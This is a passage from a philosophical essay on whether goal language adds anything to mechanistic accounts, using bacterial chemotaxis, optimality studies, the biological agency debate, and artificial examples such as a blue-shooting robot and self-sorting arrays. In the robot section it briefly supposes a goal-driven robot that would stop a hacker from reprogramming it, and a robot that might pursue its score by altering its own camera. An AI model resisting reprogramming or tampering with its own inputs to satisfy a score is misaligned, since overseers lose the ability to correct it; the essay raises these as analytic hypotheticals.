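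Bennett goes too far when he calls the goal description of the thermostat false. Both the goal description and the mechanistic one can be true if they cover the same cases. His rule for the switch also covers less than he suggests. If someone connects the same switch to an air conditioner, it will still close at 66 and open at 70, but once the room has cooled to 66, the air conditioner will run continuously and make the room colder. The mechanistic account therefore has to include the heater and the room to cover what the goal description covers. It can easily include them, so the thermostat still fails the test, but failing shows that its goal is dispensable rather than unreal.

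### Applying the condition to *E. coli*

There is a good case that *E. coli* fails as well. Aspartate, serine and MeAsp all lower CheA's activity, and the cell responds by tumbling less, so one generalization about CheA and tumbling covers all three. Bennett attributes responses that differ only in a few parameter values to a single mechanism, so differences in sensitivity between receptors would not help the cell pass.

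The goal is also a poor basis for prediction. A biologist who took food to be the goal would wrongly expect *E. coli* to swim toward glycerol, which it can use as food. To predict which chemicals will attract the cell, a biologist needs to know what its receptors detect.

The case for passing Bennett's test rests on the variety of inputs. Aspartate and galactose are chemically different, and different receptors detect them. Their signals come together only inside the cell. If meeting there is enough to make them part of one mechanism, many animals would fail the test too. An animal might detect danger by sight, smell or sound, and all these signals might meet in one group of nerve cells that makes it run. Few people would conclude that the animal did not have the goal of escaping. Bennett does not settle how far inside an organism the signals can travel before they meet and still count as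 part of one mechanism.

Different cells also climb chemical gradients in different ways. Kinosita, Ishida and colleagues (2020), in *Distinct chemotactic behavior in the original Escherichia coli K-12*, report a strain whose chemotaxis depends on swimming forward and backward rather than running and tumbling. The evolved strain without CheR is another example. But Bennett's condition applies to one system at a time, and each cell has only one of these methods.

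Bennett allows for intermediate cases, in which goal language is "permissible but not very good". An individual *E. coli*, with a handful of receptor types and one kind of response, seems to belong near the bottom of this range, so the redundancy argument is close to correct for it. The goal is a convenient summary, but the mechanism accounts for the same behavior and predicts the exceptions better.

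### Patterns and shorter descriptions

In "True Believers" (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that someone could predict everything people do from physics alone and still miss a real pattern in the world. He imagined Martians with this ability. When a stockbroker orders shares by telephone, they foresee every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But they would miss the pattern if they didn't see that he could have placed the same order with countless other movements, with the same effect on the market.

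In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett held that data contain a pattern if they can be compressed, meaning that some description of them is shorter than a full list. A thousand alternating black and white squares contain a pattern, for example, because a short rule can replace the list. This need not be a grand claim about what exists. In *Back from the Drawing Board* (1993), he describes himself as shy about drawing ultimate conclusions on reality and truth.

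The movement of *E. coli* up a gradient is a pattern in this sense, but in the record of a cell's individual moves it is a very faint one. In most parts of Lee and McShea's channel, about 52 percent of half-second moves went up. A plain list of 25,000 moves, with one bit for each "up" or "down", takes 25,000 bits. If the moves are independent, a code that makes use of the bias saves, per move,

1 + 0.52 log<sub>2</sub> 0.52 + 0.48 log<sub>2</sub> 0.48 ≈ 0.00115 bits

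This comes to about 29 bits for the whole list. Knowing that the cells tend to climb hardly shortens an exact record of how they moved.

A goal-based description is a much greater simplification for someone who only wants to know where the cells end up. "Most of them gather near the peak" can then replace thousands of tracks. It holds for many starting points, and a person can use it without knowing any chemistry. But it leaves out when each cell arrives, how tightly the cells gather and which obstacles stop them, such as the serine-poor ring.

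If exact prediction were available, nobody would need the shorter description to find out what a cell will do. A predictor could also calculate the tracks of thousands of cells from different starting points and find, without using the word "goal", that most lead to the peak. Dennett's argument therefore works against a predictor who calculates one track at a time, but not against one who compares them.

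Compression also can't distinguish goals from other regularities. "It ends up at the bottom" concisely summarizes the many paths a marble can take in a bowl, though the marble has no goal.

### Two bacteria with opposite signs

The best case for describing behavior by its goal comes from comparing species. *Bacillus subtilis* is a soil bacterium whose ancestors probably separated from those of *E. coli* more than a billion years ago. Like *E. coli*, it swims in runs and tumbles and climbs gradients of attractant. *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Rao, Kirby and Arkin, 2004) compared the two species using published experiments and computer models. They share five corresponding chemotaxis proteins, and CheR and CheB from one species even work in the other. The corresponding proteins seem to carry out the same reactions in both species, but they have different effects on swimming.

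| | *E. coli* | *B. subtilis* |
|---|---|---|
| Attractant changes CheA's activity | Down | Up |
| CheY-P favors | Tumbles | Runs |
| Cells without CheY | Only run | Only tumble |
| Cells without CheR | Only run | Run and tumble, but adapt less precisely |
| Cells without CheB | Only tumble | Run and tumble, but adapt less precisely |
| Attractant changes the length of runs | Longer | Longer |

In *E. coli*, phosphorylated CheY causes tumbles, and attractant lowers its level. In *B. subtilis*, the same molecule favors runs and attractant raises its level, so both species run longer when swimming up the gradient. Someone who relied on the *E. coli* mechanism would wrongly predict that *B. subtilis* without CheY never tumbles.

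*E. coli* and *B. subtilis* may adapt in similar ways at a more abstract level, which Rao and colleagues compare to the "same software, different machine code". *E. coli* keeps a record of past conditions in the total number of methyl groups on its receptors. In Rao and colleagues' model of *B. subtilis*, methyl groups at one site make a receptor more active and those at another make it less active, and the record is the difference between the numbers at the two sites. The equation for this difference has the same form as the equation for the total in *E. coli*, so both models have integral feedback.

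This part of the comparison is less certain because Rao and colleagues inferred many of the interactions from mutants, and their model did not reproduce the rapid loss of methyl groups that follows any change in attractant. According to *Transient dynamic phenotypes as criteria for model discrimination*, *B. subtilis* has three adaptation systems, none of which adapts exactly on its own, and it seems to need at least two of them for chemotaxis.

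Three statements apply to both species, at different levels of detail: attractant makes runs longer, signaling activity returns to its earlier level, and the cells climb gradients. The third covers the most cases, since it also applies to the strain that swims forward and backward and to the strain that climbs without CheR. *Feedback Control Architecture and the Bacterial Chemotaxis Network* (Hamadeh, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) notes that most bacteria have several versions of the *E. coli* proteins and more complex pathways, so the third statement probably covers many more mechanisms.

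Biologists can use this statement to make predictions. Suppose they find another species that climbs the gradient by lengthening its runs, and they learn that attractant raises its CheA activity. Attractant can raise or lower CheA activity, and CheY-P can favor runs or tumbles, but only two of the four combinations move the cell up the gradient. If the signal passes through CheY as in the other two species, CheY-P should therefore favor runs. A complete account of *E. coli* alone would suggest that it favors tumbles.

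But the prediction depends only on the fact that the new species climbs gradients. Calling a higher concentration its *goal* adds nothing to the inference. A biologist could always compare *E. coli* and *B. subtilis* without using the word, as long as "gradient climbing" implies persistence and plasticity, and not just that some cells happened to move up. Persistence and plasticity are most of what a physiologist means by a goal.

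Describing what the cells climb toward can still be useful. *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, a modeling paper, explains that some bacteria respond mainly to the state of their own metabolism rather than directly to chemicals around them. Such a cell may climb a gradient of food just as *E. coli* does, but it should ignore a chemical that doesn't affect its metabolism. The term "gradient climbing" doesn't capture this difference, but naming the end state does, as would a list of the gradients that each species climbs.

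A result is also not a goal just because different mechanisms can produce it. Heat, acid and viruses can each kill a bacterium by a different mechanism, but death is not the cell's goal, because the cell does not move toward it persistently.

### What a mechanism can leave open

A complete account of how *E. coli* swims may not explain why it has this mechanism rather than another. The usual answer is natural selection. For example, Rao and colleagues suggest that the extra feedback loops in *B. subtilis* protect it against mutations and chance variations in the amounts of its proteins, although they don't know why it would need more protection than *E. coli*. This kind of answer gives the loops a function rather than a goal.

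A model that includes how the proteins interact can often be used to predict what would happen if someone altered the mechanism. A record of every molecule during one swim would not be enough. In simulations by Rao and colleagues, changing the amount of CheR altered the steady level of CheY-P in *E. coli* but made little difference in *B. subtilis*. No one could have predicted this difference from the goal, which is much the same in both species. Predicting from the goal can even be misleading when an organism has only one way to reach it. "It will get there somehow" may be a good prediction about an animal with many ways to catch a rabbit, but an *E. coli* cell without CheY has no other way to climb a gradient.

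It is harder to learn what different mechanisms have in common from the mechanisms themselves. Someone could fully know the mechanisms in both *E. coli* and *B. subtilis* and still not notice that their reversed signs cancel. To notice it, they would have to work out how each pair of signs affects the cell's path and compare the results.

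## What goal language does in research, and the case against it

Biologists often know what an organism achieves while they are still looking for the parts that achieve it, and they rarely have two complete mechanisms to compare. Describing the goal can help them find a mechanism, summarize it, compare it with others and recognize when it has broken down, though some of this help is temporary.

### Looking for a mechanism

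Hartwell, Hopfield, Leibler and colleagues (1999), in *From molecular to modular cell biology*, argued that biologists should look for "modules" in cells, groups of molecules that together carry out a function fairly separate from the cell's other functions. One of their examples is the bacterial chemotaxis system. No single protein in it climbs a gradient, so which proteins belong to the module depends on what they achieve together.

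One successful search they describe concerns nerve cells, which signal with brief electrical pulses. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley measured how the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane affects the flow of sodium and potassium through it. Their equations let them calculate the shape of the pulse and how its speed depends on the width of the nerve fiber, before anyone knew anything about the proteins that let the sodium and potassium through.

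But Hodgkin and Huxley needed a precise description of what the membrane did, and they could have written it without knowing what the pulse was for. The example is a better argument for studying cells above the level of single molecules than for talking about purposes.

Knowing only a system's goal also leaves too many possible mechanisms, just as knowing an amplifier's inputs and outputs doesn't reveal its wiring. A goal narrows the search much more when a theorem ties it to a particular kind of organization, as one ties exact adaptation to integral feedback. Researchers can then look for something that accumulates the error, even if they don't yet know which molecule does it.

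Systems biologists call such connections "design principles". The philosophers Pierre-Alain Braillard and Sara Green have argued that these principles are also explanatory, because they show why a system with a certain capacity must be organized in a certain way. A complete account of *E. coli* would include the methyl groups that accumulate the error, but it would not show that other exact and robust systems need something similar.

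The search ends once someone finds the mechanism. A design principle remains true after that, but it is only a statement of what exact adaptation requires, so it would hold even if adaptation didn't benefit the cell.

### What chemotaxis might maximize

Optimality studies rely more heavily on goals. A researcher assumes that a behavior maximizes some quantity, calculates which behavior would maximize it, and compares the result with what the organism does.

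For chemotaxis, the usual comparison is with an experiment that Jeffrey Segall, Steven Block and Howard Berg published in 1986. When they gave cells a short pulse of attractant, the motors turned counterclockwise more than usual for about a second, then less than usual for about three seconds. The cell in effect compares the attractant level over the last second with the level over the few seconds before it.

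Clark and Grant (2005), in *The Bacterial Chemotactic Response Reflects a Compromise Between Transient and Steady State Behavior*, assumed that a cell's strategy maximizes the attractant the cell meets before it divides. They scored possible responses on how fast cells first move up a gradient and on where the cells end up after spreading out. A response that did best on one score did badly on the other. A compromise between the two closely resembled the measured response.

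In 2010, Antonio Celani and Massimo Vergassola made a different assumption and looked for the "maximin" response, the one whose worst result in any surroundings is as good as possible. Suppose cells with one response collect 10 units of attractant in a steady gradient and 2 in a changing one, while cells with another collect 6 and 5. The first response has the higher average, but the second is the maximin response because its worst result is 5 rather than 2. According to *Bacterial strategies for chemotaxis response*, cells show the maximin response in experiments. The paper concludes that adaptation evolved to cope with changing surroundings, not to widen the range of concentrations that cells can respond to.

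Both pairs of researchers reproduced roughly the same curve from different assumptions, and biologists had known that curve for about twenty years, so the match is weak evidence that cells maximize either quantity.

Measurements with other attractants are a better test. In *The Role of Adaptation in Bacterial Speed Races* (2016), Wong-Ng, Melbinger and colleagues, including Celani and Vergassola, found that average run length stayed the same over more than a thousandfold range of aspartate concentrations but roughly doubled between 1 micromolar and 3 millimolar serine. If exact adaptation protects cells in any surroundings, they should adapt exactly to serine as well. A defender could reply that a lot of serine is harmful, but then the cells are not simply maximizing their uptake of attractant.

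The best strategy also depends on the environment a researcher assumes. Godány, Khatri and Goldstein (2017), in *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments*, simulated a "speculator" that compares the present concentration with its long-term average. It tumbles and stays where it is if the present is better, and swims away if it is worse. In some environments, the speculator did as well as the strategy of *E. coli*.

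Berg and Purcell's claim that bacteria come close to the physical limit of sensing turned out to be wrong for *E. coli*. They had calculated that a cell could in principle measure the change in concentration during one run with an error smaller than the change itself. Mattingly and colleagues point out that the calculation does not show that cells do so.

They also dispute a later claim that the marine bacterium *Vibrio ordalii* comes within a factor of about 6 of the limit. That estimate assumed that the cell starts a new measurement every 0.1 seconds. A real cell could go on averaging for about 0.45 seconds, and the best possible precision grows with the cube of this time. The bacterium is therefore further from the limit by a factor of about

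(0.45 / 0.1)<sup>3</sup> ≈ 91

Calculating the limit was still useful, because without it nobody could have said that *E. coli* loses most of the available information, or looked for the loss inside the cell. It also suggests looking for mutants that come closer to the limit. If some do, the shortfall in ordinary cells probably reflects the resources needed to do better, or competing tasks, rather than a limit of the machinery. Endres mentions one possible competing task, exploring patchy surroundings. Noise in the signaling pathway produces occasional very long runs, which may help cells explore even if they make climbing less precise.

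### What climbing is worth to the cell

Keegstra, Carrara and Stocker (2022) observe in *The ecological roles of bacterial chemotaxis* that biologists know much more about how bacteria perform chemotaxis than about why. Swimming and chemotaxis take up 2 to 4 percent of the protein in an *E. coli* cell, which could otherwise go toward growth.

Keegstra and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Ni and colleagues tested whether this investment benefits cells. Ni's team grew ordinary cells together with a mutant that could not swim or perform chemotaxis, and varied the main food source to change how fast the cells grew. In well-mixed liquid, the mutant outcompeted the ordinary cells on every food source. The researchers then added a bead that slowly released amino acids, which gave the ordinary cells gradients to climb. With the bead, the ordinary cells outcompeted the mutant on poorer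 foods, where cells took more than about 70 minutes to double, but the mutant still did better on richer foods.

Yet *E. coli* keeps making its swimming equipment when it grows faster than that. Keegstra and colleagues suggest that the cells may be preparing for nutrients to run low, or that they use amino acids as cues to find better places rather than as food. Other bacteria also swim toward chemicals that seem to serve as cues. *Helicobacter pylori*, which lives in the stomach, swims toward the bleach that immune cells produce, possibly because the bleach is a sign of inflamed tissue. *B. subtilis* swims toward ethanol at concentrations that slow its own growth, perhaps because it preys on the microbes that make ethanol.

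These suggestions are about the benefit of climbing the gradient, and so about the function of chemotaxis. Researchers could not decide between them by studying CheA or CheY further. They have to compare how well cells reproduce in different surroundings, which they can do without using the word "goal".

### Summarizing and comparing

Of the four uses, summary is the easiest to do without. "The cells gather near the peak" conveniently describes a real pattern, but someone who knows the mechanism could work out that pattern from it.

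Comparisons are different, because no single mechanism contains information about another. Hartwell and colleagues compare bacterial chemotaxis with the system that budding yeast uses to detect a chemical signal from potential mates. The two systems have unrelated parts, but both respond sensitively over a wide range of concentrations by using reactions that specifically switch off active receptors. Someone has to notice that the systems achieve the same thing before it makes sense to ask whether they do it in the same way. As with *E. coli* and *B. subtilis*, this step would still be necessary even if we knew each mechanism completely.

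Okasha identifies another use of goal language, as shorthand in evolutionary biology. A goal belongs to the whole organism rather than to a single trait, so biologists who say what an ant "wants" assume that its traits work together toward one end. Okasha calls this "unity of purpose".

The assumption is sometimes false. A parasite called the lancet liver fluke makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp its jaws to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. The ant's foraging still serves the ant's survival. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, males with a certain version of the X chromosome produce no Y-carrying sperm. They produce far fewer sperm than other males, but the version spreads because all of their sperm carry it. Both traits have evolutionary explanations, but a biologist who treated the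 ant or the fly as a single agent would misunderstand them.

Okasha concludes that goal language conveys a real fact that talk of functions alone leaves out. A list of functions would indeed omit it, but a biologist could supply it without mentioning a goal, by adding that nearly all of these functions promote the organism's own reproduction.

### Judging malfunction

Biologists still need a standard of malfunction once they know the mechanism. Even a complete account of how a cell without CheY works does not establish whether the cell is defective.

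The science writer Philip Ball thinks that goals provide this standard. In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, he argues that errors can exist only where there are goals, and his example is the machinery that corrects errors when a cell copies its DNA. Hartwell and colleagues describe this machinery as a fail-safe. The enzyme that adds each new piece of DNA also checks it, and other proteins later repair the mistakes the enzyme missed. Cells can survive the loss of either process but not both.

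A chemist can describe a mismatch between the two strands of DNA without calling it an error. It counts as an error because the copying machinery's function is to copy DNA accurately. The concept of function is enough to justify calling it an error, and biologists already use that concept when they say that a diseased kidney is failing.

Neither kind of standard explains why something went wrong. Knowing that a wound should heal does not help predict when one will fail to close or when a tumor will form.

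### The dispute over biological agency

Some biologists and philosophers want to give goals a larger role. They argue that all organisms, including bacteria, are agents, capable of goal-directed activity that they determine themselves. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, call this "a concept without a research program". They mainly dispute the claim that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency.

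Advocates of agency often point out that organisms behave differently in different contexts. DiFrisco and Gawne answer that biologists can include more of the context in the mechanism. A stem cell's genes do not explain on their own which type of cell it becomes, but they may when combined with signals from the surrounding tissue. DiFrisco and Gawne give the same answer about wholes that influence their parts. The voltage across a nerve cell opens and closes the channels in its membrane, and the channels in turn change the voltage, but biologists explain this without calling the voltage an agent.

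They also doubt that anyone could test whether "the organism as a whole" causes something. An experimenter can change a protein, a temperature or a behavior, but cannot change the whole organism while leaving its parts alone.

They object that explanations by goals are circular unless something other than the outcome shows what the goal was. If a stem cell dies instead of maturing, they ask, was death its goal? They do not think persistence and plasticity solve the problem, since animals tend toward death from many different starting points.

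The charge of circularity is fair when someone infers a goal from a single outcome, but weaker when the proposed goal leads to a prediction. If a biologist says that the goal of *E. coli* is a higher concentration of attractant, an experimenter can move the peak concentration and see whether the cells follow. Death as a supposed goal also fails the test of persistence, since if a vet saves a dying dog, nothing in the dog's body works to bring about the death that was prevented.

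DiFrisco and Gawne conclude that goal-directedness in most organisms is just adaptation by natural selection. Some insects lay their eggs on car hoods and panes of glass, apparently mistaking them for water, which DiFrisco and Gawne reasonably explain as an evolved behavior that misfires in new surroundings. But to describe the misfire, a biologist has to distinguish the surfaces that now attract the insects from the water that made the behavior useful to their ancestors. If "goal-directed" means only "adapted", this distinction needs another name. The same distinction is needed when *E. coli* climbs a gradient of MeAsp, which attracts it but isn't food.

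Ball replies that DiFrisco and Gawne have made a category error, because agency is something to explain and not a rival explanation. Scientists can explain photosynthesis and melting by the behavior of molecules, but they still find both concepts useful. He agrees that some advocates of agency claim too much, but he thinks natural selection explains too little about behavior. It may explain why foxes chase hares, but not when a particular fox will give up or which way the hare will turn. He suggests that a theory of agency would explain how animals weigh hunger, danger and effort and choose between conflicting goals.

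This reply successfully defends a modest concept of agency, which is compatible with both mechanism and natural selection, but it does not show what the concept can do for research. Physiologists and psychologists already study hunger, fear and decisions, and Ball describes what a theory of agency might achieve, not what it has achieved. Fulda supports agency, but in *Naturalizing Biological Agency* he accepts a stricter test. He thinks an account of agency has to show that agency is indispensable to explanations. Nobody has shown this, at least for bacteria.

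### Whether observers supply the goals

DiFrisco and Gawne reject agency but accept that organisms are adapted to certain ends. Okasha considers a more radical possibility, that observers project goals onto nature. The explanations of how a tadpole becomes a frog, how a salamander regrows a leg and how a salmon finds its home stream are quite different, and in his view understanding one process tells us nothing about the others. Perhaps the processes share only that each strikes people as the work of someone aiming at a result.

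"Nothing" seems too strong. Integral feedback helps to explain both the calcium level in a cow's blood and the tumbling of a bacterium, so a biologist who understands one will find the other easier to understand. But not every process called goal-directed has integral feedback, and some machines have it too. Okasha may therefore be right that goal-directed processes as a whole do not form a natural kind, even if some of them belong to smaller groups that do.

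Projection would also not make every goal attribution false. Gardeners decide which plants count as weeds, and weeds may have little in common apart from annoying gardeners. But bindweed grows back after someone cuts it, whether or not anyone calls it a weed. Similarly, people may group bacteria with migrating salmon because both remind them of human effort, but the bacteria still return to a peak.

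Psychologists have good evidence that people see purposes too readily. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. Most viewers described the shapes as chasing, bullying or helping one another. DiFrisco and Gawne treat this as an illusion. Ball objects that the viewers were partly right, because they detected the real purpose of Heider and Simmel, who had planned the movements to suggest a story. This is a fair point about the film, but it does not help anyone tell which bacteria, if any, have purposes.

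Other experiments use time pressure. DiFrisco and Gawne describe a 2020 study by Roberts and colleagues in which people judged whether statements were true, sometimes with less than 3.2 seconds to answer. Some statements made an unwarranted claim of purpose, such as "The Earth has an ozone layer in order to protect it from UV light". Others were reasonable, such as that schools exist to help people learn. When they had more time, people who believed in supernatural beings with intentions accepted more of the unwarranted statements than others did. Time pressure affected the answers of nonreligious people more.

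Scientific training does not seem to remove the tendency. In 2013 Deborah Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston asked physical scientists at leading American universities to judge similar statements. The scientists accepted fewer unwarranted purpose-based explanations than students and other adults did, but they too accepted more when they had to answer quickly. In a second study, the physical scientists did no better than humanities scholars.

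Some of these results might come from haste rather than a belief in purposes. The ozone layer does protect living things from ultraviolet light, so a hurried reader could agree that it has this effect and miss the words "in order to". Even if the bias is real, it does not show that any particular claim about a bacterium is false. It matters more for the philosophical debate. Okasha notes that Mayr and Nagel both assumed they knew which processes were goal-directed, apart from a few hard cases, and they tested their definitions against those judgments. If people see purposes too readily, such judgments are poor evidence for a definition.

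### The spider that seemed to plan

The *Portia* spider's detours show how goal language can mislead a researcher about a mechanism. The spider first looks over the terrain, apparently with care, so an observer might say that it wants the prey, has planned a route and remembers where it is going.

Okasha, drawing on a 2011 book by the psychologist Louise Barrett, argues that explaining the detour by beliefs and desires would make it harder to understand, because the simple rule about horizontal lines is enough to lead the spider along the most direct route.

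The evidence against planning may be less decisive than this suggests. Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson, who study these spiders, still described the spiders' detours as planned in 2016. A spider could choose its route in advance by following a rule about horizontal lines, so evidence for the rule doesn't rule out planning.

In either case, the mistake would be about what happens inside the spider, not about where the detour leads. It is risky to infer that an animal has a plan because it has a goal. Physiologists made a similar inference when they concluded from a steady body temperature that the brain must contain a reference value, as did Berg and Purcell when they concluded that a cell achieves what it could achieve.

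### How far other words could replace "goal"

A biologist could describe *E. coli* in terms of control and function, without mentioning goals. The cells move toward higher concentrations of attractant, return if something carries them away from a peak, and probably have this ability because it brought their ancestors food. This description leaves out hardly anything, though it is longer than "the cells seek attractant".

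Explaining bacterial chemotaxis requires both functional and control terms. Functional terms alone would imply that food is the goal of every swim, which is wrong in a gradient of MeAsp, an attractant that is not food. But with only control terms, there is no reason to call a cell without CheY defective rather than merely different. Control terms can also mislead, since saying that a cell "regulates its distance from the peak" suggests that it measures the distance, which it does not.

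Replacing "goal" with "function" or "feedback" would lose more meaning in the case of a rat that stops pressing a lever once it no longer wants the food. There, "goal" refers to something in the animal that helps cause the behavior, and neither replacement means the same thing.

Researchers who study optimality can replace the word "goal" with "objective" or "the quantity that selection maximizes", but they still have to decide whether to score a cell by how fast it climbs an attractant gradient, how closely it stays near the peak, or how much attractant it meets in the worst surroundings. A complete list of the cell's reactions would not determine which score to use.

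## Goal language for artificial systems whose workings are described

If a full description of how something works rules out its having a goal, the clearest case should be a short computer program. Anyone can read every line of such a program, whereas nobody has a complete list of the reactions in an *E. coli* cell.

### A robot that shoots at blue things

The blogger Scott Alexander (2011), in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, imagined a robot with a camera and a laser. Its program makes it move forward a certain distance, sweep the camera across the scene and measure the color of the image. If the amount of blue passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires at the blue area and carries on. An observer would probably say its goal is to rid the world of blue things.

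Alexander argued that a robot programmed to shoot at blue objects does not have the goal of minimizing blue. If a gray projector casts a hologram of a blue object, the robot fires uselessly at the hologram and not at the projector. If someone covers its camera with a lens that inverts colors, it shoots at yellow things and does nothing to remove the lens. In his view the robot only executes its program, and the goal belonged to the people who had it built. Philosophers would call the robot's purpose derived.

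A commenter named Richard replied that this was like saying that a thing made of atoms cannot have a goal. He described the robot as a control system in which the controlled quantity is the number of blue objects, the set point is zero, and firing the laser reduces the error. A hologram is a disturbance that the system cannot correct. He compared the robot to a room thermostat, which is just a temperature-sensitive switch once removed from the wall but keeps the room at a steady temperature when mounted. A candle placed beside the mounted thermostat makes the rest of the room colder, which nobody could predict from the switch alone.

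Richard's point also applies to the program, which contains an instruction to fire but nothing about what a laser does to a blue object. Another commenter joked that blue aliens who thrive on laser energy would take the robot for an automatic baby feeder. The same program would then keep blue things alive, so even the complete program is only part of the mechanism that gets rid of them.

Still, "the number of blue objects" is a poor description of what the robot controls. With both the hologram and the lens, the blue in the camera image doesn't match the blue objects present, and the robot responds to the image. It doesn't control the blue in the image very well either. It moves forward in the same way whether or not there is blue nearby, so it never turns toward a blue object off to one side or goes back for one it has missed. It shows little persistence beyond firing again at an object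 that survives a shot and is still in view at the next sweep. There is less reason to attribute a goal to it than to *E. coli*, and it also fails Bennett's condition because it makes one kind of response to one kind of stimulus.

Alexander used a stricter test. He wrote that a robot whose goal really was to kill terrorists would stop a hacker from reprogramming it, because otherwise more terrorists would survive, whereas the blue-shooting robot would let the hacker proceed. He eventually granted that the blue-shooting robot has a goal in Richard's sense, and restated his claim, which was now that such goals are not reflective or independent of context. That seems right, but not every goal should have to pass the hacker test. When illness raises a body's thresholds for sweating and shivering, the body defends the higher temperature rather than resisting the change.

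The commenter Wei Dai proposed a robot that behaves the same way but has a different program. The program contains a model of the world as a flat grid of colored squares, a score that falls as the number of blue squares rises, and a fixed prediction that any blue square the robot shoots will change color. It represents a goal, as Okasha's proposal requires. But the world isn't a flat grid, so Wei Dai asked what the robot "actually wants". One commenter answered that it wants fewer blue squares in its grid, and that altering its camera would work as well as shooting. Another thought it wants fewer blue squares in the world as its current model describes it. So finding a goal stored in a program does not always settle what the goal is.

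### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal criterion that can separate some of these cases. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy (the rule linking what it observes to what it does) if its actions had different effects on the world. The paper states this definition in terms of causal models, which specify which variables affect which others, and derives a procedure for finding agents from data.

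Suppose the laser painted things blue instead of destroying them. Alexander's robot would keep firing. Its policy does not depend on what the laser does, so by this criterion it is not an agent. Wei Dai's robot would also keep firing, because its prediction about the laser is fixed. A third robot that had the same score but could learn what its laser does would stop. One of Alexander's commenters had made a similar point in 2011, that the original robot's decisions do not depend on how they affect the future.

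To apply the criterion, a researcher has to decide what counts as the system's actions, which changes in their effects to consider, and how much of the system's history to include. The last choice can reverse the result. If someone replaces a heater with an air conditioner, the thermostat keeps switching at the same temperatures, so the thermostat alone fails the criterion. But an engineer who knew about the replacement would have wired the thermostat differently, so the thermostat and its designer together meet it.

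*E. coli* gives a similar result. If CheY-P made the motors run rather than tumble, an individual cell would drift down the gradient and never correct the mistake, so it would fail the test. Its lineage may pass, because over many generations selection would probably favor cells that moved up the gradient again. Physiologists attribute a goal to the individual cell's swimming, so this criterion is narrower than their sense of goal-directedness.

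### Numbers that sort themselves

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, looked for goals in sorting algorithms taught in introductory computer science courses. They wanted a system so transparent that nobody could attribute a surprising result to an undiscovered part. They defined a "goal" as a state that a system can reach, to some extent, despite various obstacles, a definition close to persistence and plasticity.

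A sorting program normally acts on a list from outside. Zhang and colleagues instead gave each number, which they called a cell, its own copy of a rule for swapping places. Under the "bubble" rule, a cell swaps with its left neighbor if that neighbor is larger, or with its right neighbor if that one is smaller. Under the "insertion" rule, a cell moves only left, and only once the cells to its left are in order. Under the "selection" rule, a cell swaps into the leftmost place unless a smaller number is already there, in which case it applies the same test to the next place to the right.

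The cells sorted themselves from random starting orders. Zhang and colleagues then "froze" some cells, which could not start a swap but could still be moved by other cells. With one, two and three frozen cells, arrays following the bubble rule ended with an average of 0, 0.8 and 2.64 cells out of order, fewer than the traditional version left. Sorted order is therefore a goal of the array by the group's definition, although no cell contains the sorted list.

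No step in the rules checks whether a move had the desired effect, so Zhang and colleagues describe the process as free of feedback. But each swap gives a cell a new neighbor to compare itself with, so the result of one swap affects the next. This loop runs through the array, much as the outer loop of *E. coli* runs through the water.

They also report that the arrays show "delayed gratification", moving away from the goal for a while to get closer later. They measured progress by the proportion of cells larger than the cell to their left. A short example shows how much the result depends on this measure.

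| Array | Neighboring pairs in order | All pairs out of order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 4 1 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 1 4 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 2 4 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 3 | 0 |

The first swap is a step backward by the measure in the middle column, but every swap is progress by the measure in the last column. Under the bubble and insertion rules, each swap exchanges two neighbors that are in the wrong order, which always reduces the number of out-of-order pairs by one. As long as swaps happen one at a time, this is also true with frozen cells.

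The group's main evidence that the backtracking solves a problem is that their index of it rose with the number of frozen cells. Under the bubble rule, the index rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.37 with three. The insertion rule showed a similar trend, from 1.1 to 1.19, and the selection rule showed no clear trend. But the index compares each gain with the loss before it, and under the bubble and insertion rules, an observer who counted all the pairs would see no losses. Frozen cells change the route, but these numbers don't show that the array goes backward in order to get around them.

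The most discussed result came from mixing cells with different rules. Zhang and colleagues measured the proportion of cells that had a neighbor with the same rule. It was about 0.5 at the start and end, as expected by chance, but rose in between. As a control, they ran mixtures in which the two kinds of cell had different labels but followed the same rules.

| Mixture | Peak with different rules | Peak in the control |
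|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 |

No cell's rule refers to its neighbors' rules. Differences in speed probably explain the clustering. Sorting an array of selection cells takes about 1,100 swaps, compared with about 2,450 for each of the other two kinds. The faster cells get close to their places first and so spend some time next to one another. Zhang and colleagues tested this by using only the values 1 to 10, each ten times, so that cells with the same value could stay clustered without disrupting the sorted order. The clusters lasted to the end only in mixtures that included selection cells, and the researchers accept that differences in speed can explain this.

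They also suggest that the clustering aims for a particular level, such as 0.69. Supporting that would require scattering the clusters partway through a run and seeing whether they formed again. A ball thrown the same way each time also reaches the same height, but it does not return to that height if something knocks it off course.

In Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*, Levin wonders whether the cells might in effect prefer predictable neighbors, and likens the clustering to a hidden motive. The neuroscientist Karl Friston answers that any process of this kind can acquire a teleology "in conversation, but only in conversation". The mechanics work without this teleology, although it can be a helpful way to talk.

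Friston suggests looking for a quantity that sorting minimizes, perhaps as simple as the sum of the squared differences between neighbors. For the array 3 2 1, that sum is

(3 − 2)<sup>2</sup> + (2 − 1)<sup>2</sup> = 2

The sum of squared differences between neighboring numbers is 2 for both 3 2 1 and 1 2 3, so it does not distinguish descending from ascending order. It also rises to 5 when the array passes through 2 3 1 on the way from one to the other. The number of pairs out of order works better, since it falls with every swap and reaches zero only when the array is sorted. But a marble rolling to rest in a bowl also ends at its lowest possible height. A researcher who finds such a quantity can describe concisely where a process ends, and still has to decide whether to call that end a goal.

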